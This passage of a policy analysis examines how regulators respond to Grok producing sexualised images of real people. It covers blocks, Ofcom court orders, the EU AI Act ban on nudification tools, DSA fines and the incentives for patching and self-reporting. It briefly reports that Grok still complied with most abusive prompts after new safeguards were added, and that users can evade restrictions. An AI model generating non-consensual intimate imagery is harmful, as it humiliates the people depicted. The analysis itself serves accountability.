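A government can impose a block without working out whether the fault lies in the model, the filters or the platform. A block also puts pressure on the company, which loses users every day until it acts. But it doesn't restrain users abroad, and people inside the country can often get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Punto Informatico reports that a VPN is also enough to avoid X's own restriction, which stops people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the Grok app.

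The condition for lifting a block matters as much as the decision to impose it. In late January, after new safeguards had been introduced, Grok still complied with most of the prompts in Reuters' retest. A government could therefore keep a block in place until the product passes a retest through every route to the feature, then repeat the test a month later and restore the block if the product fails.

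In Britain, Ofcom must ask a court for an order of this kind. The court can require payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom reserves such applications for the most serious cases of ongoing non-compliance. A successful patch therefore makes a block much harder to justify, even if the earlier breach was serious. This is sensible because a block is meant to stop harm, and Ofcom can punish past conduct with a fine. A company could exploit the rule by patching whenever a hearing approached and relaxing its safeguards afterwards, but the court can make interim orders, which would leave less time for this.

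### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned some AI systems that make sexual or intimate material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates the law's final adoption to 29 June, so companies had about five months to prepare.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes both parts of the ban in full. The first covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it, with an exception for people who have a defence under national law.

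A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material. The ban also applies to a general-purpose tool if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

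| Case | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes | This is its intended purpose |
| A general image editor that produces nude pictures of real people on request and has no effective safeguard | Yes | The result is foreseeable and reproducible |
| An editor with well-tested safeguards that a skilled user defeats by retraining the model | Probably not | The user had to make a significant technical change |
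| A company that uses a general editor to make a fake sex scene of a real actor without consent | Yes, for that company | It used the tool for this purpose |
| A nude picture of an invented adult | No | It shows no identifiable person |
| A tool that brightens an existing nude photograph | No | The edit doesn't expose more of the person |
| A clothed person edited into an ordinary bikini | Probably not | The result may not show intimate parts |

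The last case is a large gap, because much of what researchers counted in January showed people in underwear or swimwear. A woman whom strangers have edited into a bikini may feel just as humiliated, but she may have to rely on other laws. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could clarify how much an image has to show to fall under the ban.

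In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the law, called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for apps built to undress people, but for a general image editor the ban works more like a safety standard, since the product can stay on sale if its safeguards are good enough. Parliament had wanted this from the start, and its position in March exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

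A developer that only patches reported cases would therefore not comply, because it must also prevent misuse that it could have foreseen. A safeguard that blocks the reported wording but fails on an obvious variant would probably be inadequate. The word "reproducible" also favours testing over counting complaints. An authority that gets the same result from several plain requests has good evidence against a product even if no victim has come forward.

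The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A small "nudify" business with a turnover of 1 million euros could be fined at most 70,000 euros, so removing its app from the market may matter more than fining the owner.

### How a patch affects penalties and incentives

A patch affects some of the factors used to set a DSA fine more than others. It can shorten the duration of the breach by ending the failure to reduce a risk, but it can't make up for a missing risk assessment. It limits further harm but doesn't make the earlier harm less grave. If the company later removes the safeguard and breaks the same duty again, the recurrence counts against it.

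Some leniency for quick repairs is useful, because each extra day can mean many more victims. Too much of it makes prevention a poor investment. In an invented example, a safeguard costs 10 million euros whether the company builds it before launch or afterwards. If the company launches without it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the regulator will discover the harm, impose a fine of 40 million and make the company add the safeguard. Waiting therefore costs an average of

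0.5 × (40 + 10) = 25 million euros

The company saves money by building the safeguard first. But if the regulator cuts the fine by 90 per cent for a quick repair, waiting costs 0.5 × (4 + 10) = 7 million, and the company saves money by launching without the safeguard. The reduced fine would have to exceed 10 million to make prevention cheaper. Lawsuits and lost customers also make waiting more expensive, so a real regulator could reduce the fine somewhat more than this calculation allows.

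Severity creates a different problem when a company finds a fault that nobody else knows about. It can repair the fault quietly or also report it. If q is the chance that the regulator would otherwise find out, reporting is cheaper only if

fine after reporting < q × fine after discovery

If a company that stays silent has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined 30 million euros, its expected fine is 15 million, so a company that comes forward should pay less than that. If a regulator gives the same discount for a quick repair whether or not the company reported the problem, companies have no financial reason to report, because those that stay silent often pay nothing.

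The largest penalty reductions should therefore go to companies that tested their product, found the fault themselves and reported it before anyone asked. Companies that repair a fault after a regulator's letter should get a smaller reduction. Ofcom's leniency over X's age gate rewarded only the speed of the repair, since Ofcom had found the fault. One such decision about a narrow defect does little damage, but if Ofcom regularly dropped cases this way, companies would learn to wait for its letters instead of looking for faults themselves.

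### Enforcing existing laws or adding bans

Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risks of Grok, and few kinds of online content are as clearly illegal as child sexual abuse material. She argues that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences in this case, it will struggle with more contested risks such as disinformation and addictive design. She also points to American pressure on the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly, which a new ban does not remove.

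There are other reasons to enforce existing law first. Authorities can't use the ban to punish anyone for the images of January 2026, because it didn't yet apply. They will also need time to interpret terms such as "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and companies may challenge the authorities' first decisions in court. Lawmakers can also pass a ban and claim success while the offices that enforce it are understaffed.

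The best argument for the ban is that existing duties leave gaps. The DSA's systemic-risk duties don't cover small "nudify" sites, and neither those duties nor the Online Safety Act clearly covers what people make in Grok's standalone app. The ban depends on what a system can do and how well its provider has protected it, so an authority doesn't have to show that the provider runs a very large platform or that the harm is systemic. Providers also know before launch that they need a safeguard, whereas under a general duty to reduce risks they have to work out which measures are enough.

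Regulators can sometimes get this clarity without a new ban by specifying measures under an existing law. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. This approach applies to many companies at once, but only within the scope of the Online Safety Act.

The EU ban is justified for small sites and standalone generators because existing law leaves large gaps there. But the Commission already had the power it needed to deal with Grok's public account on X. In that case, other platforms would learn more from a decision on whether X broke the DSA than from the ban about what they must check before launching a similar feature.
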